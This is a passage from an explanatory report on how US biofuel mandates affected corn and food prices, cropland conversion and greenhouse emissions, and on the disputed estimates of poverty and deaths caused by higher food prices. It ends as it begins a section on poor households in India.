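The main weakness of this estimate is that it uses temporary changes in weather to infer the effect of a lasting mandate. Merchants can cover one bad harvest from storage, but they can't keep doing so to meet a mandate every year, so its initial effect could be larger than the estimate. Farmers can adjust far more over a decade than in one season, so the lasting effect could be smaller. Roberts and Tran (2012) modelled the transition and found that the mandate could have worsened the initial price spike. They found that the mandate could account for 11 to 30% of the increase in food prices between 2005 and 2011, depending on the elasticities before and after the change.

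### A corn price without the mandate

In *Commodity Storage and the Market Effects of Biofuel Policies*, Carter, Rausser and Smith (2017) studied only corn and used storage to distinguish lasting changes in demand from temporary shortages. After a drought, corn for immediate delivery gets expensive and merchants empty their silos. The futures price for the following harvest rises much less, because traders expect a normal crop. If traders learn instead that dozens of distilleries will open in two years, merchants store more corn and both prices rise.

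The researchers fitted a statistical model to American data from 1961 to 2005 on corn stocks, futures prices, the gap between futures and current prices, and an index of world economic activity based on shipping rates. They then projected the price of corn from 2006 onwards, using actual changes in the world economy, American harvests and the cost of storage, but leaving out all other shocks. They attributed the gap between projected and actual prices to ethanol.

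Between 2006 and 2014, the price averaged 31% above the path, with a 90% interval of 13 to 54%. These figures are differences in logarithms, which understate large changes. In ordinary percentages, the average is about 36% and the interval is 14 to 72%.

The gap was 27% in the 2006–07 season, fell to about 10% for two seasons after the financial crisis, when drivers bought less fuel, and then rose above 50% in 2010 and 2011, when harvests were poor. The 2006–07 gap appeared before most of the new distilleries had opened, and Carter and colleagues found that merchants had already begun storing corn for them. This answers much of Baffes and Haniotis's objection about timing, since prices can rise before ethanol production does. It is hard to confirm directly, though, because merchants' expectations are difficult to measure, according to *Did the Renewable Fuel Standard Shift Market Expectations*,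 from the Bank of Canada.

Carter and colleagues removed more causes than Mitchell did, and removed them more carefully, but they still attributed whatever remained to ethanol. A foreign drought or an export ban could therefore inflate their estimate. As a test, they applied the method to 1999–2005, before the expanded mandate, when the gap should have been close to zero. The gap was 8%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero but is about a quarter of the main result.

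For their second estimate, they added a permanent demand for 1.3 billion bushels of corn to the fitted model and calculated the new long-run price, a method that does not rely on a remainder. The answer was again 31%, but with a 90% interval of 5 to 95%. The agreement is reassuring, although both estimates use the same model and an interval that wide rules out little.

One of the three, the agricultural economist Aaron Smith, later extended the work in *Effects of the Renewable Fuel Standard on Corn, Soybean and Wheat Prices*, with funding from the National Wildlife Federation, a conservation group. He used only the 2006–2010 harvests because events such as a severe South American drought made later projections less believable. The real price of corn averaged $2.15 a bushel in the five seasons before the expansion and $3.81 in the five after it. He estimated that it would have averaged $2.90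 without the expansion. By this estimate, the mandate explains about 55% of the increase in corn prices, and the same calculation gives a little over 40% for soybeans and wheat. These shares are large, though smaller than Mitchell's 70 to 75%, which covered more crops, all biofuels and a different period.

### Which price, and which ethanol

The published estimates differ partly because they measure different things.

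| Estimate | Price | Extra demand | Price rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts and Schlenker | Four staples, worldwide | All the ethanol required in 2009, less returned feed | 20% (95% interval 14–35%) |
| Carter and colleagues | American corn, 2006–2014 average | Ethanol beyond its pre-2006 trend | 31% (90% interval 13–54%) |
| Carter and colleagues | American corn, long run | 1.3 billion bushels a year | 31% (90% interval 5–95%) |
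| Aaron Smith | American soybeans, 2006–2010 | The 2007 expansion | 19% (80% interval 2–55%) |
| Aaron Smith | American wheat, 2006–2010 | The 2007 expansion | 20% (80% interval 9–49%) |

Ethanol should raise the price of corn more than food prices in general, because distillers buy corn directly and only some other buyers can switch to wheat or rice. The effect on retail prices is smaller still, because the price of a box of cereal also covers wages, packaging and transport. According to Mitchell, the White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated in May 2008 that ethanol had raised retail food prices by about 3% over the previous year. That can be true even if ethanol raised the price of corn by 30%. A family that buys whole grain and mills it at home bears more of the rise in grain prices, because these other costs make up much less of what it pays.

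The hardest question is how much ethanol refiners would have used without the law. Carter and colleagues assumed that production would have grown from 3.9 billion gallons in 2005 to 8.8 billion in 2014, in line with the earlier trend. Actual use in 2014 was 13.4 billion. But oil was expensive for most of that period, and refiners also value ethanol because it raises the octane rating of gasoline, so even without the law they might have bought more than Carter and colleagues assumed.

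Carter and colleagues discuss a model by the economist Bruce Babcock in which the amount of ethanol refiners would use without government support depends on how they value it. If they care only about its energy, which is about a third less per gallon than gasoline's, they would have used 7.7 billion gallons a year. If they value a gallon of ethanol the same as a gallon of gasoline, they would have used 13 billion. Carter and colleagues' estimate implies that each extra billion gallons raises the corn price by a little under 6%. Applying this to the difference between each figure and actual use in 2014, the mandate raised the price by about 32% in the first case and 2% in the second.

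They give two reasons to prefer the lower figure for ethanol use. First, ethanol usually sold at a price closer to its energy value than to the price of gasoline. Second, Babcock assumes in his model that the distilleries already exist, but investors might not have built them so quickly without a guaranteed market. Both arguments are good, but neither gives an exact baseline. At times the law required no more ethanol than refiners would have used anyway. *Commodity Price Volatility in the Biofuel Era* describes how it stopped constraining them for a while at the start of 2009. Even then, the distilleries that the law had encouraged still existed.

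IFP, a think tank that opposes the mandate, attributes all 15 billion gallons of biofuel to the law. Its *How Biofuel Mandates Raise Food and Energy Prices* (2022) reports that EPA economists who pooled earlier studies in 2013 found a 2 to 3% rise in corn prices for each billion gallons the law required. IFP multiplied this by 15 to get a rise of 30 to 45%. Carter and colleagues attributed only 5.5 billion gallons to the law, which would give a rise of 11 to 17% at the same rate per gallon. Lark and colleagues used a 31% rise in corn prices to estimate how much land American farmers had converted, so their results also depend on how much biofuel is attributed to the law.

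A reasonable central estimate is that the expanded mandate raised the price of corn by 20 to 30%, assuming ethanol production would otherwise have grown slowly. If high oil prices would have led companies to build most of the distilleries anyway, the law itself could have raised the price by only a few percent. This difference matters more for judging the law than for people buying food, because the corn went into fuel either way.

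### The biofuel surge of 2026

In late February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the fighting disrupted shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. *Global biofuel output to jump nearly 70% by 2030* (Angel, Reuters, 22 September 2026) reported that crude oil prices had risen by nearly 40% since the war began, and corn and sugar prices by about 20%. Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, the United States and the European Union had proposed or adopted higher biofuel mandates.

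The mandates are only one possible cause of the rise in corn prices, which has as many possible causes as the one in 2008. The disruption in the strait has made fertiliser scarce, and the American harvest is smaller than last year's. Higher oil prices make tractors more expensive to run and ethanol more attractive to refiners, whether or not a law requires them to use it.

American ethanol probably explains little of the price rise directly, because distillers' corn use, net of returned feed, is forecast to grow by only about 0.4% of the American crop. Even if American farmers and consumers had to absorb all of that increase, the elasticities of 0.11 and 0.05 imply that prices would rise by less than 3%. Traders may be buying ahead of larger mandates elsewhere, as merchants did in 2006, but nobody has yet estimated how much that adds to prices.

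The pressure on cooking oil is easier to see. Biofuels International's *Global biofuel demand to grow by nearly 70% as food prices rise* describes a June 2026 study by Transport and Environment, which campaigns for electric vehicles and so has an interest in showing that biofuels are harmful. The group expected biofuel use to grow by 30% this year and 70% by 2030. Vegetable oil prices were already at their highest since 2022, and Brazil and Indonesia were limiting exports of crops used for biofuel. If other exporters do the same, vegetable oil prices could rise much as rice prices did in 2008.

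Chatham House, a London think tank, and the Forest Stewardship Council, which runs a certification scheme for forest products, produced the study that Reuters covered. They also projected growth of nearly 70% by 2030, and estimated that fully implementing every proposed mandate would require another 36 million hectares for biofuel crops, an area about the size of Germany. They warned that demand may grow faster than certification systems can. That may be true, although the council has an interest in promoting certification.

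Transport and Environment estimates that an extra 130 million hectares of land would be needed if biofuels supplied 20% of the world's road fuel, a share that Indonesia and Brazil are aiming for at home. The much smaller figure of 36 million hectares covers only mandates that governments have proposed or adopted. Some of that land could come from other crops, so the figure is not a forecast of forest clearing.

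In 2007 the four staple crops covered about 600 million hectares, so taking 36 million hectares of average quality from them would remove about 6% of their calories. Based on the measured elasticities, the price would rise by roughly 37%, or by about 25% if a third of those calories came back as feed. The true effect is likely to be smaller if governments miss their targets or farmers have several years to prepare. It could be larger for vegetable oil, which many of the new mandates rely on.

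Farm groups describe the same expansion as good for food supplies. AgWired's *New Study Shows Benefits of Biofuels Expansion* (2026) covers a report that U.S. Farmers and Ranchers in Action commissioned from the consultancy S&P Global Energy. The report presents biofuels as a source of both food and energy security. It projects that world production could triple by 2050 in a high-growth scenario, and that selling gasoline with 15% ethanol nationwide would add demand for about six million acres of American corn by the same year. The group represents people who sell the crops and hope to gain partly from higher prices.

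Their argument has some merit, because farmers who expect steady demand invest more and merchants keep larger stocks. Carter and colleagues found that without ethanol, merchants would have held less corn going into the severe American drought of 2012, and stocks would have fallen further. Corn still cost 32% more that year than they estimate it would have without the ethanol boom. Larger stocks made the market more resilient to the drought, but buyers paid for them through higher prices in ordinary years.

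## Measuring land conversion from fields and satellites

Higher crop prices lead farmers to plough up grassland, and satellites can detect the ploughed fields, which may make land conversion easier to measure than a price effect. Searchinger's team had to simulate where farmers would clear land, but Lark and colleagues could start from records of what American farmers had done. Lark's team concluded that corn ethanol was probably worse for the climate than gasoline, and critics then examined the team's calculation almost line by line.

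### From the fuel law to the field

Lark and colleagues assumed that if Congress had not expanded the Renewable Fuel Standard in 2007, refiners would have used only as much ethanol as the 2005 law required, which was roughly what they needed anyway to meet clean-air rules for gasoline. Compared with this baseline, the expansion added 20.8 billion litres (5.5 billion gallons) of ethanol a year. Making that much ethanol takes nearly 1.3 billion bushels of corn, after subtracting the by-product that is fed to livestock. Using Carter and colleagues' storage method, Lark and colleagues estimated that the expansion raised the price of corn by 31% (95% interval 5 to 70%) and the prices of soybeans and wheat by about 20%.

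Farmers can respond to higher prices by planting corn on fields that used to grow something else. The researchers studied 3.6 million fields, covering 92% of American corn land, and estimated how prices affect the chance that a farmer plants corn after a given crop. They found that the higher prices added 2.8 million hectares of corn a year, an increase of 8.7%. Much of this came from farmers growing corn on the same field year after year instead of rotating crops.

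Farmers can also bring new land into cultivation. To measure this, Lark and colleagues used the National Resources Inventory, a USDA survey that records land use at fixed sample points. They estimated how often farmers switched land between crops and pasture as crops became more profitable, and how often they moved land into or out of the Conservation Reserve Program (CRP), which pays farmers to keep fields under grass or other permanent cover, usually for 10 to 15 years. They estimate that between 2008 and 2016, higher prices led farmers to convert an extra 1.8 million hectares to crops and to retire 0.4 million fewer hectares. The net increase in cropland was 2.1 million hectares (the figures don't sum exactly because of rounding), about the size of Wales.

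The researchers used satellite maps only in the last step. The survey gives the county of each sample point but not its exact position, so they used the maps to find converted fields and identify their soil types. They estimated that ethanol had increased conversion by 26%, which makes it responsible for about a fifth of all conversion in those years. They could not tell which conversion ethanol had caused, so within each region they attributed the same share of every converted field to it.

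Some of the damage is to water rather than climate. Corn needs a lot of nitrogen fertiliser, and Lark and colleagues estimated that the changes increased nitrate leaching from farmland by 5.3%. Nitrate contaminates groundwater, so ethanol can harm people who drink from rural wells even if they can afford more expensive food.

### How ethanol came out worse than gasoline

Converting a hectare released an average of 181 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent from soil and plants, or 320.4 million tonnes in total. The land that farmers would otherwise have retired would have absorbed another 77.3 million tonnes. Together that makes 397.7 million tonnes, which the researchers spread over 30 years, as EPA does:

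**397.7 million tonnes ÷ 30 years ÷ 20.8 billion litres a year = 637 grams per litre**

A litre of ethanol contains 21.46 megajoules of energy, so this is 29.7 grams per megajoule. The extra fertiliser also gives off nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas, which adds 9 grams. To compare ethanol with gasoline, Lark and colleagues took EPA's 2010 estimate of ethanol's total emissions and replaced one number in it:

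| Grams per megajoule | EPA's 2010 estimate | With the new figure |
|---|---|---|
| Land-use change in the United States | −3.8 | 38.7 |
| Land-use change abroad | 30.1 | 30.1 |
| Everything else | 46.9 | 46.9 |
| Total | 73.2 | 115.7 |
| Difference from gasoline (93.1) | −21% | +24% |

About a quarter of the new total still comes from EPA's simulation of land clearing abroad. The same replacement makes ethanol 12.5% worse than gasoline in California's estimate but leaves it 3% better in GREET's. Lark and colleagues acknowledge that a full recalculation would be better than replacing one figure.

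The 95% interval for the increase in cropland, 1.8 to 2.5 million hectares, leaves out the uncertainty about prices. If the land response is proportional to the price rise, a 5% rise would add only about 0.35 million hectares, and ethanol would be about 10% better than gasoline, while a 70% rise would add almost 5 million hectares.

### Who was arguing

The longest critique was *Comments on “Environmental Outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard”* (2022), by Taheripour, Mueller and colleagues. Farzad Taheripour works at Purdue, where GTAP is based, and has published land-use estimates from that model. Another co-author, Michael Wang, developed GREET and had also challenged the 2008 study. The new results cast doubt on the low estimates from both models, so the two had a professional interest in the outcome. Their co-authors worked at Argonne, the University of Illinois and two small companies.

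Lark, Hendricks and colleagues answered within weeks in *Reply to Taheripour et al.* (2022). The critics responded in May in *Response to comments from Lark et al. regarding Taheripour et al.* (2022). The Renewable Fuels Association, the ethanol trade group, hosts a copy of that response, which lists no funder.

The original researchers all worked at universities. Their funders included the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy, and the National Wildlife Federation, a conservation group. Argonne is a Department of Energy laboratory, so the department supported people on both sides.

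### Was the land really grassland?

Taheripour and colleagues examined aerial photographs of fields in two counties, one in Nebraska and one in Iowa, where the satellite map showed a lot of new cropland. They also looked at how green each field was in spring, summer and autumn, because crops green up sharply in summer while grass changes less. Many of the fields seemed to have been idle for less than ten years, and farmers appeared to bring them back into use when corn prices rose. Ploughing this recently idle land releases much less carbon than ploughing old grassland.

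Lark and colleagues replied that they had used the survey, not the satellite map, to estimate how much land farmers converted and whether it had been pasture or CRP land. This answers the objection about area but only part of the objection about carbon, because they used the satellite map to choose the soils. Taheripour and colleagues pointed out that the two sources define pasture differently. The map shows about 380 million acres of "grassland/pasture", while the survey shows about 120 million acres of pasture, most of it managed for forage. The map does not identify CRP land at all.

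The aerial photographs are weaker evidence than they look because the critics did not sample the country at random. They also support part of the original argument. If farmers plant idle fields when corn gets expensive, higher prices do bring land into cultivation, and the remaining question is how much carbon that land holds.

Researchers also disagree about "cropland pasture", land that farmers use for crops in some years and grazing in others. In the farm census, its area fell from 24.4 million hectares in 2002 to 5.2 million in 2012. Taheripour and colleagues think this land could have met much of the new demand for crops with little loss of carbon. Lark and colleagues left the category out because its definition had changed and farmers' answers depend on how they interpret the question. The change in definition explains part of the fall, but nobody in the exchange showed how much.

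Taheripour and colleagues also found that almost all of the regional estimates of how crop returns affect switching between pasture and crops were statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is a weakness, but it affects the smaller part of the result, because Lark and colleagues had already said that most of their estimated conversion came from CRP land.

The critics blame the conversion of CRP land on Congress, which reduced the programme's limit from 32 million acres in 2008 to 24 million, so some land would have left even without ethanol. But the limit does not determine what farmers do with the land afterwards. By the critics' own count, 37% of the land that left the programme between 2002 and 2017 became pasture. Crop prices presumably influence what farmers choose, although an estimate based on prices could attribute to ethanol some conversion that the lower limit made possible.

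### How much carbon the soil lost

The largest disagreement is about soil. Lark and colleagues estimated carbon losses with a formula that other researchers had fitted to 176 measurements of grassland converted to crops. Taheripour and colleagues argued that the formula describes old, undisturbed grassland, and that it could overestimate losses by a factor of two to eight where the true change is small. Lark and colleagues replied that many of the measured sites had previously been ploughed, mowed or heavily grazed, and that, as far as they knew, nobody had rigorously checked GREET's soil figures against field measurements.

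Taheripour and colleagues found that two Canadian studies, from places much colder than the American Midwest, supplied 27% of the measurements. Most of the samples came from the top 15 to 38 centimetres of soil, but Lark's team had applied the formula to a depth of one metre.

USDA's *Review of Recent PNAS Publication on GHG Impacts of Corn Ethanol* (2022) argued that a field leaving the CRP should not lose more carbon than it gained while in the programme. To lose about 180 tonnes per hectare after 15 years under grass, it would have had to gain 12 tonnes per hectare a year, but the rate in USDA's own model is about 1. USDA also estimated that all the CRP land in the country gained at most 8 million tonnes a year, or 120 million in 15 years, whereas Lark's team had attributed a loss of 320 million tonnes to a small part of the country's farmland.

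This is the strongest objection in the exchange, although the comparison is not exact. Some of the converted land was pasture rather than CRP land, some had been under grass for longer than 15 years, and the 320 million tonnes includes carbon in plants as well as soil. USDA's rate also comes from a model, and direct measurements before and after conversion are scarce. But assuming 30 years under grass instead of 15 still implies a gain of 6 tonnes a year, six times USDA's rate.

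The critics also accused the researchers of counting nitrous oxide twice, because standard estimates of ethanol's emissions already include fertiliser. Lark and colleagues answered that EPA had based its farming figures on regional averages and counted the extra emissions from land conversion separately. That seems a reasonable defence of the comparison with EPA's estimate. It is a weaker defence of the comparison with GREET, which uses national fertiliser statistics that should already include whatever farmers applied because of ethanol.

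Recalculating the comparison with gasoline shows how much these objections matter:

| Change to the calculation | Ethanol compared with gasoline |
|---|---|
| None | +24% |
| Remove the 9 grams of nitrous oxide | +15% |
| Halve the carbon lost from converted and unretired land | +8% |
| Use USDA's rate of carbon gain for 15 years | −5% |
| Use USDA's rate and remove the nitrous oxide | −15% |

Ethanol's emissions would match gasoline's if the carbon losses were about a quarter of the published estimate. None of these changes gives the 20% saving that the law requires of conventional biofuel, but that result depends on EPA's 2010 figure for land clearing abroad. With GREET's much lower figure and USDA's carbon rate, ethanol's emissions would be about 32% lower than gasoline's.

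### Before and after, or with and without?

Taheripour and colleagues argued that rising yields had made new land unnecessary. They calculated that the extra ethanol needs 10.9 million acres of corn. The returned feed saves 5.5 million acres, partly by replacing soybean meal, and the growth in corn yields between 2008 and 2016 saves another 9.6 million. By their calculation, American farmers therefore need 4.3 million fewer acres than in 2008.

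This compares 2016 with 2008, but measuring ethanol's effect requires comparing 2016 with how it would have looked without the extra ethanol. As Lark and colleagues pointed out, yields might well have risen anyway. If they had risen by the same amount without the extra ethanol, farmers would have needed 9.6 million fewer acres instead of 4.3 million fewer. The critics' own figures therefore imply that ethanol kept 5.3 million acres (2.2 million hectares) in use.

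In May they made a better argument, based on how yields respond to price. If yields increase by 0.175% for each 1% rise in price, a 31% rise in corn prices and the smaller rises for soybeans and wheat would save as much land as the ethanol needs. This challenge is serious because corn should not have stayed 31% more expensive if yields responded that strongly and farmers also planted more land. Lark and colleagues had said that their price estimate already allowed for a yield response, so the result again depends on that estimate, which has an interval of 5 to 70%.

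Alarcon Falconi, Kazemiparkouhi and colleagues (2022), from the consulting firm Environmental Health & Engineering and two universities, disputed that estimate in *Inconsistencies in domestic land use change study*. They noted that Lark's team had based its price effect on 2006–2010, the only five-year period since 2006 when corn prices and ethanol use rose together. From 2006 to 2021, the correlation between the two was 0.13. Corn prices followed oil prices much more closely.

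Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Falconi et al.*, accepted these observations but called them irrelevant. They had not simply compared prices before and after the mandate, and Carter and colleagues' long-run estimate, which does not depend on any particular years, was the same. The low correlation is weak evidence because, once ethanol use levels off, droughts and oil prices can move the corn price up and down while ethanol keeps its average higher.

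Alarcon Falconi and colleagues also objected that the modelled price without the mandate was below the full cost of growing corn in 8 of 11 years. Lark and colleagues replied that the price always exceeded operating costs, such as seed and fertiliser, which determine what farmers plant. This is convincing for a single season but less so for a decade, since farmers eventually have to replace their machinery. Lark and colleagues also argued that their estimates of the effects on prices and land area fell within the range of other studies. Their emissions estimate was high mainly because of their figure for carbon lost per hectare, which is also where USDA's objection is strongest.

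### The effect of a law and the effect of an industry

The title of the 2022 study attributes its results to the Renewable Fuel Standard. Taheripour and colleagues thought this was wrong, because refiners had used more ethanol than the law required in every year from 2006 to 2010. In 2007 they used 6.9 billion gallons, 47% more than required, and compliance credits cost almost nothing. Refiners had other reasons to use ethanol, namely the tax credit, expensive oil, and the need to replace MTBE, a gasoline additive that was being phased out.

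Lark and colleagues replied that their baseline already included the ethanol needed to replace MTBE, and that further use would not have been profitable without the 2007 law. But they added that their results reflected increased demand for ethanol "regardless of the source of such increases". The critics treated this as an admission, but the original study had said much the same, though its title and abstract gave a different impression.

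A law can have a smaller effect than the industry it covers, because companies might have made most of the product without the law. Lark and colleagues estimated that each extra billion gallons of ethanol added about 0.38 million hectares of new cropland. Actual ethanol use in 2014 was 13.4 billion gallons, and Babcock gives two baselines for what it would have been without the law. At Lark's rate, the law had added about 2.2 million hectares by then under the lower baseline (7.7 billion gallons) and 0.15 million under the higher one (13 billion). Compared with a world without ethanol, the same rate gives about 5 million hectares for the whole industry, although nobody has shown that it holds for a change that large.

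All three answers are consistent with the same fields and satellite images. A legislator deciding whether to repeal the mandate needs to know the law's effect, but even that may not predict the effect of repeal. Lark and colleagues suspect that lowering the requirement now would change relatively little, because companies have already built the distilleries.

In its 2018 report to Congress, EPA concluded that land conversion was probably due at least partly to the mandate, according to the agency's *Notice of the Final Biofuels and the Environment* (2025), but it could not separate the mandate from other causes. For the third report, published in January 2025, EPA tried to estimate how much biofuel existed because of the mandate before attributing any environmental damage to it. In the 2023 draft, it quantified this only for corn ethanol, as Zimmerman reported in *RFA: 3rd Triennial Biofuels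 Report “Needs Work”*. The draft also combined corn and soybeans when estimating effects on land, which makes ethanol's share harder to isolate.

EPA's *Biofuels and the Environment* (2025) found only a modest increase in biofuel use, and so concluded that the law had a "modest negative effect on the environment". It described the effects of the whole biofuel industry as more significant. These findings do not settle whether ethanol is better than gasoline, because the report leaves out greenhouse gases, as EPA's *Third Triennial Biofuels Report to Congress (RtC3)* (2021) explains. Congress requires a separate assessment of those gases.

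Even the modest finding was controversial. Growth Energy, an ethanol trade group, argued in *Comments on EPA Third Triennial Report of Biofuels and the Environment* (2023) that EPA's draft substantially overstated the damage, and that some data showed the law had no effect on ethanol production. Tom Vilsack, then secretary of agriculture, told the speaker of the House that the final report had "critical omissions" and "overreach in the analyses presented", according to Biofuels Digest's *EPA publishes third RFS impact report but USDA disagrees with assessment* (2025). The law requires EPA to consult USDA on these reports, so one of EPA's official advisers was publicly disagreeing with it. EHS Daily Advisor noted that Vilsack was known for supporting crop-based fuels.

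### EPA's estimate for the new fuel rule

EPA had to attribute land conversion again when it set the fuel volumes for 2026 and 2027, because federal agencies must check whether their decisions could harm endangered species. EPA's *Biological Evaluation of the Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Set 2 Rule* (2026) gives these estimates for 2027, based on the volumes the agency had proposed in 2025:

| Source | Extra fuel (billion gallons) | Extra cropland (million acres) |
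|---|---|---|
| Corn ethanol | 0.228 | 0.101 |
| Diesel from soybean oil | 2.705 | 2.596 |
| Diesel from canola oil | 0.908 | 0.276 |
| Indirect effects | – | 0.725 |
| Total | 3.841 | 3.698 |

The total is about 1.5 million hectares, which EPA presents as an upper figure. Its estimates for the final volumes are lower. For corn ethanol, the table implies 0.44 million acres per billion gallons, less than half the rate in the 2022 study. *Land use effects of biofuel production in the US* lists estimates from other studies of past conversion that fall between the two, at 0.5 and 0.64 million acres per billion gallons, compared with 0.95 million from Lark's team.

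EPA does not know where the new cropland would be, so its researchers used a computer to pick about 3.8 million acres of grassland, pasture, shrubland and wetland at random. In most cases they repeated this 500 times to estimate the chance that farmers would convert any given acre. They warned that there might be no additional soybean land, because fuel producers could import more oil, exporters could sell less abroad, or food companies could switch to other oils.

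EPA concluded that the rule was not likely to harm the protected species, partly because it was too uncertain about the chain of causes to link the rule to any particular parcel of land. Treating uncertainty this way favours whoever creates the demand, because when a harm reaches the land through a market, nobody can identify the parcels affected, even if their total area is large.

### What better measurements could settle

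The disagreement about soil carbon is mainly about data. Researchers could resolve much of it by sampling CRP fields before and after farmers plough them. USDA has started a programme to measure soil carbon on CRP land, and Taheripour and colleagues noted that Lark would be one of the collaborators. Better records would also help establish how much land farmers converted. One release of the National Resources Inventory shows that they converted 4.6 million acres of pasture to crops between 2007 and 2012, while another shows 6.4 million.

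Researchers may disagree about whether to call a field "pasture" or "cropland" if it grew corn, lay idle for six years and then grew corn again, and more data would not settle the question. They can avoid the disagreement by reporting how long each field had been out of crops and how much carbon it held, instead of labeling it.

The disagreements about yields, the CRP limit and the law itself concern the baseline. A satellite image can show that a farmer replaced grass with corn, but not whether the farmer was responding to ethanol demand, Chinese imports or the end of a CRP contract. To identify the cause, researchers need to know the baseline, meaning what the farmer would have done otherwise.

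Economists would normally look for a natural experiment, a real event that changes one factor in some places and not in others. Ethanol is hard to study this way because it raises the price of corn for farmers far from refineries too, which leaves no unaffected region to compare with. Comparing land near refineries with land farther away would therefore miss much of the effect. Companies may also build refineries where they expect corn production to grow, so the refineries may not have caused all of the conversion around them. A study cited in *Land use effects of biofuel production in the US* found that farmers converted 2.7 million acres within 50 miles of refineries between 2008 and 2012.

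## From food prices to hunger and deaths

In 2011 Indur Goklany, a long-standing critic of biofuels, estimated how many people they kill by making food more expensive. In *Could Biofuel Policies Increase Death and Disease in Developing Countries?* (2011), he put the toll at no fewer than 192,000 deaths a year. The estimate is a multiplication:

**people pushed into poverty × yearly death rate among the poor = yearly deaths**

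The number of people came from simulations that used World Bank models. According to a press release quoted by Grist, biofuel production above its 2004 level would push more than 35 million people in developing countries into absolute poverty in 2010. Goklany took the death rate from World Health Organization statistics, which gave at least 5,270 deaths a year for every million people in absolute poverty. Dividing 192,000 deaths by that rate gives 36.4 million people, so he must have used roughly that figure.

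### Redoing the sum

*Poverty effects of higher food prices* (De Hoyos and Medvedev, 2009), one of the two simulations behind the estimate, linked household surveys from across the developing world to a general equilibrium model. In the simulation, a 5.5% rise in agricultural prices caused by demand for biofuels increased the share of people in extreme poverty in 2010 by 0.6 percentage points. A simpler calculation in the paper counted only the direct effect of the food price rises that households faced between 2005 and 2007. Those rises averaged 5.6% and, by this calculation, added 1.7 percentage points to extreme poverty. The two results are not perfectly comparable, because actual prices rose more in some countries than in others.

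The other simulation, by Cororaton and colleagues, included a much milder scenario. According to the Renewable Fuels Association (2011), they found that if countries met their announced biofuel targets, food in the developing world would cost only 0.5% more in 2020. The association suspects that Goklany used a more extreme scenario from the same study.

These results suggest a range for the number of people made poor. If poverty rises in proportion to prices, a 0.5% increase would make about 3.3 million people poor instead of 36.4 million. Counting only direct effects, as in the simpler calculation, would raise the number to about 103 million. The last column of the table uses a tenth of Goklany's death rate, only for illustration.

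| People made poor | Deaths a year at Goklany's rate | Deaths a year at a tenth of that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million | 17,000 | 1,700 |
| 36.4 million | 192,000 | 19,000 |
| 103 million | 543,000 | 54,000 |

The highest figure is more than 300 times the lowest.

Goklany's death rate is probably too high for this purpose. Someone who lives on $1.27 a day and loses 3% of it falls to $1.23, below the $1.25 poverty line that researchers used at the time. That person's risk of dying probably rises a little. But Goklany's method adds the whole average risk of the poor, about one death a year for every 190 people, which assumes that people just above the line have no risk of dying from poverty. The average also includes people far below the line and some who are poor because they are ill.

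But the method also leaves out people who may be in more danger. A family living on 80 cents a day was poor before food prices rose and is still poor afterwards, so the method counts no extra deaths among such families. Suppose a billion people are already poor, and higher food prices raise their death rate by half a percent, from 5,270 per million to 5,296. About 26,000 more people would die each year, even if no one crossed the poverty line.

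### The ethanol industry's reply

Much of the Renewable Fuels Association's reply attacks Goklany's record and the journal that published him, which it describes as not peer reviewed. Those criticisms are a reason to check his calculation, but they don't show which number is wrong. The association also accuses him of choosing the worst case at every step. If three inputs that are multiplied together are each twice their likely value, the answer is eight times too large. But a 5.5% rise in agricultural prices is hardly a worst case, since Roberts and Schlenker estimated that the American mandate alone raised the world price of staple crops by 20%.

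The association's price figures are not a fair summary either. It cites Cororaton and colleagues for a 1% rise in corn prices, but that rise is measured against "business as usual". If that baseline already included much of the ethanol boom, the figure leaves out much of the boom's effect on prices. The association also argues that people in developing countries get few of their calories from such grains, but corn is the main staple in much of eastern and southern Africa, and ethanol makes wheat and rice more expensive too.

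The association also complains that Goklany ignored the health benefits of cleaner fuel. It cites research that replacing 10% of American gasoline emissions with biofuels would save up to 20,000 disability-adjusted life years, meaning years of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Goklany estimated the damage at 6.7 million such years, over 300 times as many. If the true damage were close to the lowest figure in the table, cleaner air would offset about a third of it, but the people breathing that air would be Americans.

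The best argument in the reply is that higher food prices could raise poor people's incomes as well as their costs. Cororaton and colleagues found that biofuels raise the wages of unskilled rural workers in developing countries relative to those of other workers, and many of the world's poorest people do this kind of work.

### Buyers, sellers and farm workers

A household that buys more food than it sells is a net buyer, and one that sells more than it buys is a net seller. When the price of food rises, net sellers gain and net buyers lose, unless their wages rise enough to make up for it. For a small price rise, the effect is roughly:

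**% change in living standard = % price rise × (food sales − food purchases + wages × wage response)**

Food sales, food purchases and wages are shares of the household's budget, and the wage response is the percentage by which wages rise when food prices rise by 1%.

A family might spend 60% of its income on food, and get 30% of that income from selling crops and 70% from farm work. If food prices rise by 10% and wages don't change, the family is 3% worse off. If wages rise by 2%, a wage response of 0.2, it is 1.6% worse off. With a response of 0.5 it is slightly better off, and it breaks even at about 0.43. *Food for fuel* (Chakravorty, Hubert and Ural Marchand, 2019) cites short-run estimates of 0.22 for Bangladesh and 0.27 for Egypt, so a family like this would probably lose at first.

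Simulations of the 2008 crisis mostly covered this early period. In *Implications of Higher Global Food Prices for Poverty in Low-Income Countries*, Ivanic and Martin used household data from nine countries and found that higher staple prices increased poverty more often than they reduced it, and by larger amounts. But *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Food Price Changes on Poverty* found that higher food prices appear to lower global poverty in the long run.

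In *Food Prices and Poverty*, the economist Derek Headey (2018) reached a similar conclusion without a simulation, by comparing World Bank poverty estimates with changes in domestic food prices. An economic boom can reduce poverty and raise food prices at the same time, so he tried to isolate price changes that had outside causes. Higher food prices were still associated with less poverty. He attributes this to farmers responding to higher prices by producing more, which means hiring more workers and paying them more. This effect should be weaker in countries where few people farm.

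Headey calls this evidence "indicative". On the Food Security Portal, he conceded that nobody knows exactly why the relationship exists or how long the adjustment takes, and that most research on wages and food prices comes from Bangladesh and is rather old. The delay matters especially for deaths, because a wage increase three years from now does not help a child who is underfed this year.

### The estimate of 25 million new poor in India

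Chakravorty and colleagues estimated the costs and wage gains for households in India. They modelled the world's farms and transport fuel with and without the Renewable Fuel Standard, running the model 500 times with different crop yields and different assumptions about how strongly buyers respond to prices. On average, the law raised world prices in 2022 by 13% for wheat, 10% for corn and 8% for rice, but hardly changed the price of sugar. They then applied these increases to government surveys of about 100,000 Indian households, and used a separate employment survey to estimate how wages respond.

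The results for the poorest tenth of households depend on where they live and on how much of the world price rise reaches India:

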